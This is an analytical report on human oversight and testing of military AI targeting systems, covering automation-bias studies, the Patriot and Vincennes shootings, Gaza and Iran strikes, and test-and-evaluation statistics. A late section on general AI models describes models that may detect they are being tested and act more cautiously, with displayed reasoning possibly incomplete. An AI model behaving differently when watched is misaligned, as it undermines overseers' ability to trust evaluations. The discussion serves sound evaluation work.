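Holbrook, Holman and colleagues ran a simulated drone mission for *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). In each of 12 rounds, a participant saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, some marked with a symbol for enemy fighters and others with one for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer, and the participant answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had warned participants that it could be wrong, but they did not know that it disagreed at random in half of the rounds.

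In the first experiment, 135 participants reversed their answer in 58.3% of disagreements with the AI. Their accuracy in those rounds fell from 72.1% to 53.8%, little better than a coin toss. In the second, 423 online participants reversed their answer in 67.3% of disagreements, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. A plain machine that showed its answer as text changed people's minds in 65.1% of disagreements. A robot with a humanlike face and gestures had only slightly more influence.

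Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task did not resemble real military procedures. Participants were not told whether they or the robot had been right and could not look at the symbols again, and their confidence in their first answers averaged about 55 out of 100. Some deference to a partner that seems competent is reasonable under those conditions. The experiment is therefore best read as evidence of what people do when they cannot check a recommendation, like an officer who sees only a label and a set of coordinates.

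In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, using a task that people could check themselves. Respondents had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether a partly hidden aircraft was their own side's or the enemy's. In rounds with advice, they then received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst, which was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer. They did so in 23% of those rounds.

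When the advice came from AI, people with the least background in AI switched their answers about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% among people with some background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they know. But switching was not always a mistake, since the advice was often correct. Respondents also had good reason to take advice, because they averaged only 2.65 correct answers on five practice questions, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing.

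*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with an AI adviser, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These figures include trials in which the AI's advice was correct. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

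These results suggest that trained people resist bad advice better, but they do not show that training is the reason. The cadets volunteered, knew more about AI than the public did, and took the test three years later. They were also much better at the task, answering 77% of practice questions correctly, compared with 52% for the public. The difference in resisting bad advice remained after statistical adjustment for practice scores and AI background, so skill alone is a less likely explanation.

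The cadets also erred much less often than the participants in Holbrook's experiments. Part of the difference comes from how errors were counted, because Holbrook and colleagues looked only at disagreements. Another likely reason is that the cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, whereas Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a brief image.

Advice can also change moral judgements. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months with a robot or human assistant in a simulated command centre. The cadets then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. When the assistant advised them to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their answer. The proportion was almost the same for the robot (20 of 41) and the human (10 of 21). The assistant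 then gave the opposite advice, and 28 of those 30 changed their answer again.

No group answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers because they had second thoughts. Still, the choice resembles a proportionality judgement more than identifying aircraft does, and the cadets could not have settled it by looking more closely at a picture. If a system's recommendation includes an assessment of whether civilian deaths are acceptable, the officer's view may move towards that assessment.

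### When adding a person helps

A reviewer who follows some bad advice can still be useful if the person and the software do better together than either would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. They measured each difference in performance in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*) so that results from different tasks could be compared.

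People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The losses were in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as an officer does when she approves or refuses a strike. Much depended on who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Two tasks from one set of experiments they discuss illustrate the pattern:

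| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, which produces text and images. They combined 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. People with AI again outperformed people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35). AI agents searched for papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some entries may be wrong.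 The results closely match those of the earlier, manual review, which makes a large error in the overall pattern less likely.

As targeting software becomes better than its reviewers at identifying objects, human review could make the identifications less accurate. But most accuracy scores count all errors equally. A reviewer who correctly spares five civilians but mistakenly spares ten fighters lowers the score, even though the law treats killing a civilian very differently from missing a fighter.

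People working without AI are not a safe standard either, as the earlier figures on misidentification in Afghanistan show. CNA (2018), a US research organisation, describes a case in which soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men.

### The Patriot shootings

In two accidents in 2003, Patriot missile systems shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, took part in the Army's review of the accidents. His paper *Patriot Wars* (2017) reports that the system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and that the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence.

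Before the second shooting, electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and the order to make the launchers ready then caused the system to fire. Hawley doubts that the crew knew they had hit the F-18. They had fired at the false track, and the interceptor's own seeker found the aircraft.

Real attacks were rare compared with friendly flights, so the crews faced the same problem that made most flags wrong in the screening example. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a Pentagon advisory panel's count of nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have countered in the first 30 days, against 41,000 aircraft sorties by the US-led coalition. If the system mistook only one friendly flight in 5,000 for a missile, it would have produced about eight false alarms, almost as many as there were real attacks.

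An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director who had not stopped the F-18 engagement. The board also criticised training that relied on "rote drills" instead of critical thinking. Hawley considers the recommended reprimand unfair, because in both cases the crews had been told to trust the system and did what the Army had trained them to do. In 1992, after Patriot's apparent success in the first Gulf War, Hawley had warned the Army about over-reliance on the system's automatic mode. The Army nevertheless shortened training and used less experienced crews.

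This is the best-documented military case of automation bias, and much of the fault lay with people above the operators. The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley reported in 2017 that crews still made similar errors in tests when events did not follow the script, and that training had not become much longer.

### Iran Air flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, flight 655, over the Persian Gulf, killing everyone on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airport that the Iranian military also used. The ship destroyed the aircraft seven minutes after first detecting it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, and the captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds to decide whether to fire.

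The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) concluded that the ship's Aegis combat system had collected accurate data, which the crew misread. One operator picked up a military transponder signal, possibly from another aircraft near the airport, and announced that the contact was an F-14 fighter. An officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else challenged the identification. Shortly before the captain fired, another crew member reported that the aircraft was descending, as an attacker might, when it was climbing and had passed 13,000 feet.

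Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, wrote that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times, *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*). The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that the altitude error had decided the outcome. He held Iran principally responsible for letting an airliner fly into a battle, and said the captain had acted reasonably in the time available. He also recommended that designers consider having the display show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

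The official investigation does not support Kahn and colleagues' account that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output. The chairman wrote that Aegis was never supposed to identify types of aircraft, and that this remained a matter for human judgement. The crew therefore had no correct recommendation to reject, only correct measurements, which they interpreted to fit the attack they expected. A person in the loop can introduce errors as well as catch them, particularly when colleagues repeat the first interpretation to each other.

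### Lavender and Gospel

The most widely quoted claims about review times come from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Lavender had flagged as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, based on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers. The officers said staff often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that he was male. They also said the army knew from a sample that about 10% of the flags were wrong.

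The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the legal definitions. The military has been more open about Gospel, crediting it with producing targets quickly. Those statements confirm the software's purpose but not how carefully anyone reviewed the targets.

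Israel's use of both systems in its targeting is well established. The 20 seconds and the 10% remain allegations, because outsiders have not seen the records that could confirm or refute them. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think the early reports that operators had only seconds were probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

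If that is right, the danger to civilians came mainly from the standard of evidence, which a longer review would not have changed. If the original account is right, reviewers had no time to examine the evidence, even though the army knew that one in ten flags was wrong.

### The war with Iran

The pace of US strikes on Iran is better documented. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the US struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and a total of 13,000 within a month, an average of more than 400 a day. Former officials told O'Connor that the software had largely worked as programmed, but that the people behind it may have been unable to keep up. The strike figures do not show how long anyone spent on each target, because staff had prepared many of the files long before the war.

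The strike on the school in Minab also shows how review can fail. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN mission put the death toll at 157, somewhat below earlier counts, and found grounds to believe the attack was a war crime. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October, so most of what is known about the cause comes from officials who spoke to journalists.

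According to these accounts, US databases still listed the site as a military facility years after it had become a school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a tool not linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without correcting the entry. US procedure includes an optional check of the intelligence behind a target, called vetting, but it is unclear whether anyone requested it.

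Journalists' sources disagree about how much the software contributed. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former officials who blame the people who compiled the target list. Reviewers would normally have looked at the target again in the last day or two before the strike. Albergotti writes that they would have had little reason to doubt the entry unless they compared old and new satellite pictures, though an internet search could have revealed the school. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (The New Indian Express, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, adds compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems as causes. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site.

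These accounts are compatible, since people made the original mistake and Maven may then have passed it on faster than anyone could check it. No public evidence shows that a reviewer doubted the target and deferred to the software, so it would be premature to call Minab a case of automation bias. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether a person had verified the target, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). If someone did, it would still matter what they looked at, because comparing a nomination only with the database that produced it would not reveal an error in that database.

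### What reduces over-reliance

Researchers often recommend that people decide before they see the AI's output. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which measures like this, designed to make people think first, reduced over-reliance. But participants in their own experiments gave an answer before the robot spoke, and most abandoned it when the robot disagreed. Horowitz and Kahn's respondents also answered first. Neither team compared these participants with people who saw the advice at the start, so their results cannot show how much deciding first helped. Deciding first does create a record of each disagreement, which an army could use to decide when a second person should review the case.

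Some evidence suggests that training helps. West Point cadets did better than the public and paid more attention to how well-tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when they learned that the human or AI adviser had been tested extensively, and in 4.6% when testing was still under way. The public responded almost the same way in both cases. However, Horowitz and Kahn's results imply that a short introduction to AI might make some people more willing to follow it. Hawley recommends long, practical training with difficult cases that teach crews when the system fails. He bases this advice on his experience with Patriot crews, but no controlled trial has tested it on those crews.

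Research on interfaces has produced mixed results. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people relied on the AI more appropriately when the screen showed the AI's confidence, but written explanations hardly changed their reliance. The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant average benefit from showing confidence or explanations. In their 2026 update, people gained more from AI that explained its answers, though that analysis was exploratory and the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) warns that an interface with no friction can give users the impression that oversight is unnecessary. Organisations that treat an AI system as an authority can give the same impression.

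Accountability probably helps if people are held accountable for the right thing, such as accuracy. In a laboratory experiment that Linda Skitka and colleagues published in 2000, people who had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer automation-bias errors. This is limited and dated evidence for military policy, but it adds to the reasons against judging officers by the number of targets they approve. A reprimand after an accident, like the one the Patriot board proposed, comes too late to change what the crew did.

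Dividing the work between people and AI may be more promising than asking a person to repeat the machine's task. In the 2026 update, combinations in which each handled different parts of a task did better than others, although this finding is also exploratory. For a site like the school in Minab, software could compare the target list with recent images and public maps, and a person could investigate each mismatch. US Central Command has moved in this direction since the strike. The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026) reports that the command tightened its procedures and expanded the use of AI to verify intelligence. Nobody has yet published evidence of how well the new checks work.

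### Rejecting good advice

People also ignore correct recommendations, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. In targeting, this can mean letting a fighter escape, but also ignoring a correct warning that children are nearby.

Kahn and colleagues classed 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the public's as algorithm aversion, and concluded that it was far more common than automation bias. The cadets' figure is probably misleading, because the count seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and an AI adviser in four of the nine conditions, one would expect about 524 trials with AI advice, and the study analysed 516. A cadet who was right from the start had nothing to change, so it makes little sense to say that he rejected the advice.

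*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* notes that people often underestimate the reliability of an imperfect aid, partly because they expect machines to be perfect and lose trust after seeing a mistake. Hawley worries that Patriot operators who supervise too closely could be overwhelmed in an attack by many missiles at once. After the F-18 shooting, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. No more missiles came, but by Hawley's account the order took the units out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask for permission.

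Distrust can also be justified. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* summarises research suggesting that an aid with a reliability below about 70 to 75% may leave people worse off than no aid. Military Times, citing Pentagon data, puts Maven's accuracy in identifying objects at roughly 60%. The two figures come from different tasks, so they do not prove that Maven leaves its users worse off, but an officer could reasonably doubt such a system. Measures against over-reliance therefore have to help people tell good advice from bad, because a general warning to be sceptical would also make them reject correct advice.

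### From the laboratory to trained crews

Trained crews have advantages over experimental volunteers, but they can also face more pressure. They know the task better, and the West Point results suggest that this protects them to some extent. They may also have other sensors, colleagues and a headquarters to consult. However, they may have to decide under fire, whereas the cadets completed a 12-minute survey for course credit. The captain of the *Vincennes* was trained and had a full team, but he was also fighting gunboats while his ship heeled over in a sharp turn.

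Fatigue can also affect how people respond to automatic recommendations. In an experiment on undersea threats reported in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, participants used automatic cues to a sensible degree, but the cues did not improve their detection or classification of threats when they were alert. When they were tired, they became more confident in their false alarms. An officer at the end of a long shift may therefore be more certain of a false alarm, and so less likely to ask for a second opinion.

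The experiments also provide little evidence about errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not measure these errors. The reviewers in Minab may have made such an error, since nothing in the target file seems to have prompted them to ask whether the building had changed.

The greatest difference between these experiments and military use may be how often the advice is wrong. Holbrook's robot contradicted people in half of the rounds, and Kahn's adviser was wrong about half of the time, so participants had many chances to become suspicious. Useful military systems should fail much less often, but Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with variable ones. After the Patriot accidents, a US general asked how crews could stay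 vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". An officer who reviews 48 files a day from a system that is wrong once in 100 would see a wrong recommendation about every second day, and in most cases nobody would tell her which one it was.

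## What testing can show about a weapon and its operators

An officer who sees a wrong recommendation every second day, and seldom learns which one was wrong, cannot judge from experience how reliable the system is or how well she catches its mistakes. Her army can measure both with tests to which the testers already know the answers. Armed forces call this test and evaluation, and it covers how a system and its operators perform before and during use.

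### What each check must establish

A new system should pass several checks before anyone uses it in combat. The table shows these checks for software that searches satellite images for rocket launchers.

| Check | What it must establish before use | How the launcher software could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | The system meets its written specification | It finds 85% of launchers, and the specification demands 95% |
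| Validation | A system that meets the specification would serve its users' purpose | It finds 96% of launchers but also flags long delivery trucks, which the specification never mentioned |
| Developmental testing | The design works, and its engineers know where it stops working | Its accuracy collapses in snow, and nobody knows why |
| Operational testing | Ordinary soldiers can do their job with it in realistic conditions | A tired sergeant misreads the display |
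| Legal review | International law permits its use, if necessary under stated conditions | It is wrong so often that attacks based on it would be indiscriminate |

The steps overlap, and the terms vary between organisations, as Regan and Davidovic (2023) note in *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*. But the difference between verification and validation matters for civilians. If the specification sets only how many launchers the software must find, a supplier can fulfil the contract with software that flags every long truck on the road.

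Pentagon policy calls for developmental testers to be involved while officials are still writing an autonomous system's requirements. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that in practice testers have often had little part in that stage, and that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often inconsistent, poorly defined or impossible to test.

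Directive 3000.09 requires realistic developmental and operational testing of autonomous weapons, including a search for unanticipated behaviour. After the first operational test, testers must check that later changes have not weakened critical safety features. The armed service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in the weapon's design or surroundings that call for new tests. These rules may change, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon in June to update the directive within 90 days.

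### Whether software that recommends targets gets a legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its parties to determine whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law in some or all circumstances. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, Buchan (2026) argues that Lavender and Gospel are "means" of warfare, even if a person makes the final decision. The term covers equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. Software that only maps terrain or helps a pilot navigate would not need a review.

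More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, but Buchan cites a 2019 count of fewer than 20 that are known to conduct weapons reviews. The United States and Israel are not parties but also conduct reviews, which the United States expressly does as a matter of policy. US reviews cover only weapons and weapon systems, so whether targeting software is reviewed depends on how closely it is tied to a weapon. Buchan regards Israel's Iron Dome air defence as a single weapon system because nothing interrupts the chain from detecting a rocket to intercepting it. Maven can send a fire order to an artillery unit, but only after a person has approved the strike. A government could cite that approval step as a reason not to review Maven. That would be a poor reason, because a lawful gun can hit the wrong building if the software proposes it.

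The people who conduct a legal review must understand the test results, though they need not be engineers. Buchan gives the example of an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun. Tests show that it distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately otherwise. The reviewers can approve it and give commanders a checklist of the conditions in which it works. To write that checklist, they need test results from both favourable and unfavourable conditions. Buchan also warns that good results without a technical explanation may be "more luck than judgement". A state that buys a weapon must conduct its own review, whatever the seller says about accuracy.

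States disagree about how often to repeat the review. Buchan thinks a new one is needed only after a material change, while Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service. Maven's move from analysing video to supporting targeting would presumably count as a material change. Monthly retraining that slightly alters which trucks the software flags is harder to classify, and an army would have to test the software again to learn whether the change mattered.

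### Testing the parts and the whole

Regan and Davidovic argue that rigorous testing is part of a state's moral duty to prepare for war justly. AI-enabled weapons tend to be brittle, meaning that they work badly in circumstances their designers did not plan for, and operators may not notice when this happens. They are also opaque, since the software may be unable to produce an understandable explanation for a recommendation. Regan and Davidovic therefore want testing to continue as long as the weapon is in service, and they want testers to repeat parts of it whenever the weapon moves to a new environment. After a change to the weapon, testers should decide whether to retest one component or treat the result as a new weapon.

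Components need to be tested separately because they often come from different suppliers, and a failure of the whole system does not show which part to repair. But a system can be less reliable than any of its components. If a target passes through five steps, each with an independent 1% chance of error, all five will be right only about 95% of the time. Components can also fail to connect, as the analyst's tool and the target database reportedly did before the Minab strike. Each program may have worked as designed, in which case testing them separately would not have revealed the fault.

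The Pentagon's former Joint AI Center proposed testing in four stages, an approach Regan and Davidovic support. Testers examine the algorithm first, then the operator and the machine together, then the integrated system, and finally the system with real users in realistic scenarios. Regan and Davidovic recommend gradual deployment, comparing it to how hospitals let trainee doctors do more unsupervised as they gain experience. They also want testers to compare the system with the alternatives, including a person doing the same task. A commander who is told that a system is 95% accurate also needs to know whether her analysts would have scored 90% or 99%.

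The main objection to this programme is that software changes too quickly. The US military used to upgrade its software in blocks every couple of years, which left time for several stages of testing. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* reports that Jack Shanahan, a retired general who first headed the Joint AI Center, expects AI updates within hours or days during a war. Without updates, he says, the software becomes outdated and the enemy learns to corrupt it. He suggests training some people in combat units to test updates on the spot. That would be faster than sending each update to a central facility, but the testers would work under the same pressure as the commanders waiting for the software.

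### Why the operator has to be in the test

The experiments on AI recommendations found that human review can make a system better or worse. Nobody can calculate the effect from separate error rates for the person and the software. Suppose the software is wrong in ten cases out of 100, and an officer working alone is wrong in 20. Five errors remain if the officer spots half of the software's mistakes, but all ten may remain if the officer and the software rely on the same outdated photograph. Only a test of the two working together would show how many remain.

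A US experiment with an AI that flew dogfights shows how a person can change the result of a test. The AI easily beat a human pilot in simulation. The researchers then put it in a real aircraft with an experienced test pilot on board, who could switch it off. Josh Wallin, who wrote the think-tank report *Safe and Effective* (CNAS, 2025) on military testing, said that the novel manoeuvres that had excited people in simulation made the test pilots shut the AI off. Whether or not the pilots were right about the danger, the simulation had tested the AI flying in a way that a cautious pilot would not allow.

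The Pentagon's guidebook says that its models and measures for teams of people and autonomous systems are not yet comprehensive or mature. The Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), wants testers to measure operators' workload, fatigue and frustration, and its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says that surveys are often the only way to do this. Operators can report in a survey that a display is exhausting to use, but they do not know how many wrong targets they approved, so a survey cannot measure those errors.

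### A trial with planted errors

Testers can plant errors to find out whether officers catch the software's mistakes. They assemble a set of target files whose correct answers they know, and alter some so that the software's recommendation is wrong. One file might contain an old photograph of a depot that is now a school, while another might attribute a phone to its previous owner. Officers review the files as they would in a headquarters, without knowing which ones have been altered. The testers record how often the officers catch a wrong recommendation and how often they reject a correct one.

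They need both rates, because an officer who rejected every file would catch every error, and one who approved every file would never reject a good target. The testers then vary the conditions. Suppose that in each condition 50 officers review 20 files each, making 1,000 reviews, and that 100 of the recommendations are wrong. The results, which are invented, might look like this:

| Condition | Wrong recommendations caught (of 100) | Correct ones rejected (of 900) | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
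|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes per file, rested | 80 | 72 | 2% |
| 20 seconds per file, rested | 35 | 45 | 7% |
| 20 seconds per file, end of a long shift, constant radio calls | 20 | 108 | 9% |

Without any review, 10% of the targets would be wrong. Ten minutes of review removes most of the errors. In the last condition, the officers reject 20% of the wrong recommendations and 12% of the correct ones, so their decisions depend little on whether the software is right. The review barely improves the list and removes 108 correct targets. An inspector who knew only that officers had refused 128 strikes might conclude that oversight was working well.

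The last condition combines fatigue with interruptions, so it cannot show which impaired performance more. To find out, the testers would have to vary each one separately. Three time limits, two levels of fatigue and two levels of interruption make 12 combinations, and running all of them would take many officers away from their work. DOT&E recommends statistical designs that get the most information from a limited number of trials.

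Testers should plant some errors that are visible in the file and others that officers can detect only by asking for another source. If almost every officer misses a photograph's date when it is on the screen, they may need more time or better training, but training them to look for the date won't help if the screen never shows it. Testers should also plant omissions, such as a missing warning about children nearby. The experiments on automation bias mostly did not test omissions.

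It is hard to decide how many errors to plant in a test. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, officers may become more suspicious than they would be in service. But a test needs 10,000 reviews to include 100 errors if one recommendation in 100 is wrong. At ten minutes each, those reviews take 1,667 hours, compared with 167 hours at the higher error rate. A reasonable compromise is to compare the conditions using frequent errors, then run a smaller trial at a realistic rate to see how much smaller a share of the errors officers catch.

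Even 100 planted errors give only a rough estimate of how often officers catch mistakes. If officers catch 80 of them, the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 71% to 87%. The uncertainty is greater if a few officers account for most of the misses. Testers cannot recreate the fear of being killed, so even a trial with noise, fatigue and time pressure may overestimate how well officers would do under fire. An army that repeated such trials during a war would have to ensure that no planted target could reach a weapon.

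### How many trials a rare failure needs

Planted errors help because real failures may be too rare to study directly. If the software is wrong in 1 of every 100 files and officers catch 80% of its errors, a wrong target gets through about once in 500 files. The army might test the system for days without seeing one, and would then have to decide how much a run of successes proves.

Suppose the true failure rate is *p* and the result of one trial does not affect another. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When testers see no failures, they usually find the failure rate that would give this result only 5% of the time, and say with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 shows that this rate is very close to 3/*n* when *n* is large.

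| Independent trials without a failure | Failure rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | Below about 10% |
| 300 | Below about 1% |
| 3,000 | Below about 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | Below about 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

Three hundred trials without a failure would be hard to reconcile with a failure rate of 1% or more, and the true rate could be much lower. But they do not show that the system is safe enough. US forces struck 13,000 targets in the first month of the war with Iran. Over that many strikes, a 1% failure rate would mean 130 failures, and a rate of 1 in 1,000 would still mean 13.

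A single failure weakens the evidence. After one failure in 300 trials, the testers can claim only that the failure rate is below about 1.6%, and they would need about 475 trials in total, with no second failure, to get back to 1%. The same applies to the commander whose drone recognised surrendering soldiers in 999 of 1,000 trials. Her best estimate of the failure rate is 1 in 1,000, but at 95% confidence she can rule out only rates above about 1 in 210.

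The trials also have to be independent. If testers fly a drone past the same 30 vehicles ten times each, they have 300 results, but a drone that mistakes a certain tarpaulin for camouflage will probably make the same mistake on every pass. If none of the 30 vehicles has such a tarpaulin, repeating the passes will not reveal the mistake. The evidence may therefore be closer to that of 30 trials, which are only enough to support a failure rate of 10%.

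Simulation can produce thousands of trials cheaply. DOT&E considers it essential because live tests cannot cover every combat scenario, but says that testers must keep checking the simulations against physical tests. Three thousand simulated successes show how the weapon performs in the simulation, and an error in the simulation can make all of them misleading in the same way. Regan and Davidovic prefer data from actual conditions when the risks are especially high.

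### When the battle differs from the test

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials are a fair sample of the situations in which soldiers will use the system. Suppose an image-recognition program fails on one in 1,000 images taken in clear air and one in 20 taken in smoke. On a test range where 1% of the images contain smoke, it fails on about 0.15% of them. In a battle where 40% of the images contain smoke, the same program fails on about 2%, almost 14 times as often. More trials on the same range would make the 0.15% estimate more precise but no closer to the failure rate in battle.

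Testers who know about the smoke can test for it separately and report both rates, but they cannot do this for conditions nobody has thought of. Regan and Davidovic describe the range of possible scenarios as "immense, if not infinite", because these systems perform complex tasks in unpredictable surroundings. They suggest that armed forces may have to stop demanding precise figures for every risk and instead make sure that systems fail "gracefully", without causing harm. For example, a drone that cannot classify an object could break off and return.

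An enemy makes the problem worse by deliberately looking for failures. Buchan describes "evasion attacks", in which someone alters an object's appearance to deceive the software, for instance so that it mistakes a school bus for a military transport. A failure rate measures how often something goes wrong when conditions vary by chance, but an enemy who finds a pattern that fools the software can use that pattern repeatedly. A system that passed 3,000 trials because none contained the pattern could still fail nearly 100% of the time against that enemy.

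Armies can have their own specialists attack the system before an enemy does. This is useful because engineers can try to repair any weakness the specialists find. But if one team fails 300 times, the next attack may still have at least a 1% chance of success, because the team's attempts are not a random sample of what an enemy might try, and an enemy can learn from each failure.

Updates create a similar problem. Strictly speaking, 3,000 clean trials apply only to the version tested. If engineers retrain the model on images from last week's fighting, it may recognise the new camouflage but fail on something it used to recognise. Testers can rerun the old trials to check for this, although engineers who see the same trials too often may end up designing the software to pass them.

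### General AI models

Agents that combine intelligence or propose targets may run on general AI models, the kind behind commercial chatbots, instead of software trained for a single task. In June 2026 the Pentagon's chief AI officer said the department was building a network of AI agents for commanders, Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reported. Tests of such models have two further limits.

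Average scores can hide inconsistency. Suppose an agent gets 95 of 100 files right in one run. It might fail on the same five files every time, or on a different five in each run. If its errors were random, it would get only about 77 of the files right in all five of five runs, although its average score would still be 95%. An officer who asked such an agent about the same warehouse in slightly different words might get a different answer. Testers should therefore submit each file several times, with small changes that shouldn't matter, and report the share of files the agent gets right every time.

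The other limit is that a model may detect signs that it is being tested. Some general models have produced output during tests stating that they might be in a test, which does not prove that they behaved differently as a result. But if a model acts more cautiously when it detects such signs, its test results will be better than its performance in use, and more trials of the same kind will not correct the error.

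This problem does not arise with a simple image classifier, which does not represent whether it is being tested. For an agent, testers can make the test files look like routine work and compare its behaviour in trials with records of its behaviour in service. They cannot rely on reading its reasoning to find out whether it detected signs of a test, because the reasoning a model displays can be incomplete.

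### Testing in practice

The Pentagon has published a guidebook on autonomous systems and the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). The autonomy guidebook explicitly excludes "human decision aids that do not physically act", so an army that wants to test an officer and her targeting software as a team needs other guidance.

CNAS found gaps between engineers, testers and operators. It recommended that operators work with developers from early in a programme, and that officials turn broad principles of responsible AI into measures that testers can apply. It also wanted contracts to require suppliers to disclose which parts of a system use AI, because testers may not otherwise know that it contains any. A National Academies committee had already advised the US Air Force to test AI throughout its life instead of in separate phases.

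DOT&E, the office that checks the services' tests, has shrunk. Congress created it in 1983 as an independent authority, after scandals that included rifles malfunctioning in Vietnam. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by Congress's auditors, shows a partial recovery to 45 by January 2026. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had completed testing or been cancelled. In February 2026 the office's list included only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route to fielding.

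GAO found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. It concluded that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls, but did not identify any that had. The public also has less information, because the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July 2026, according to a letter from lawmakers published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

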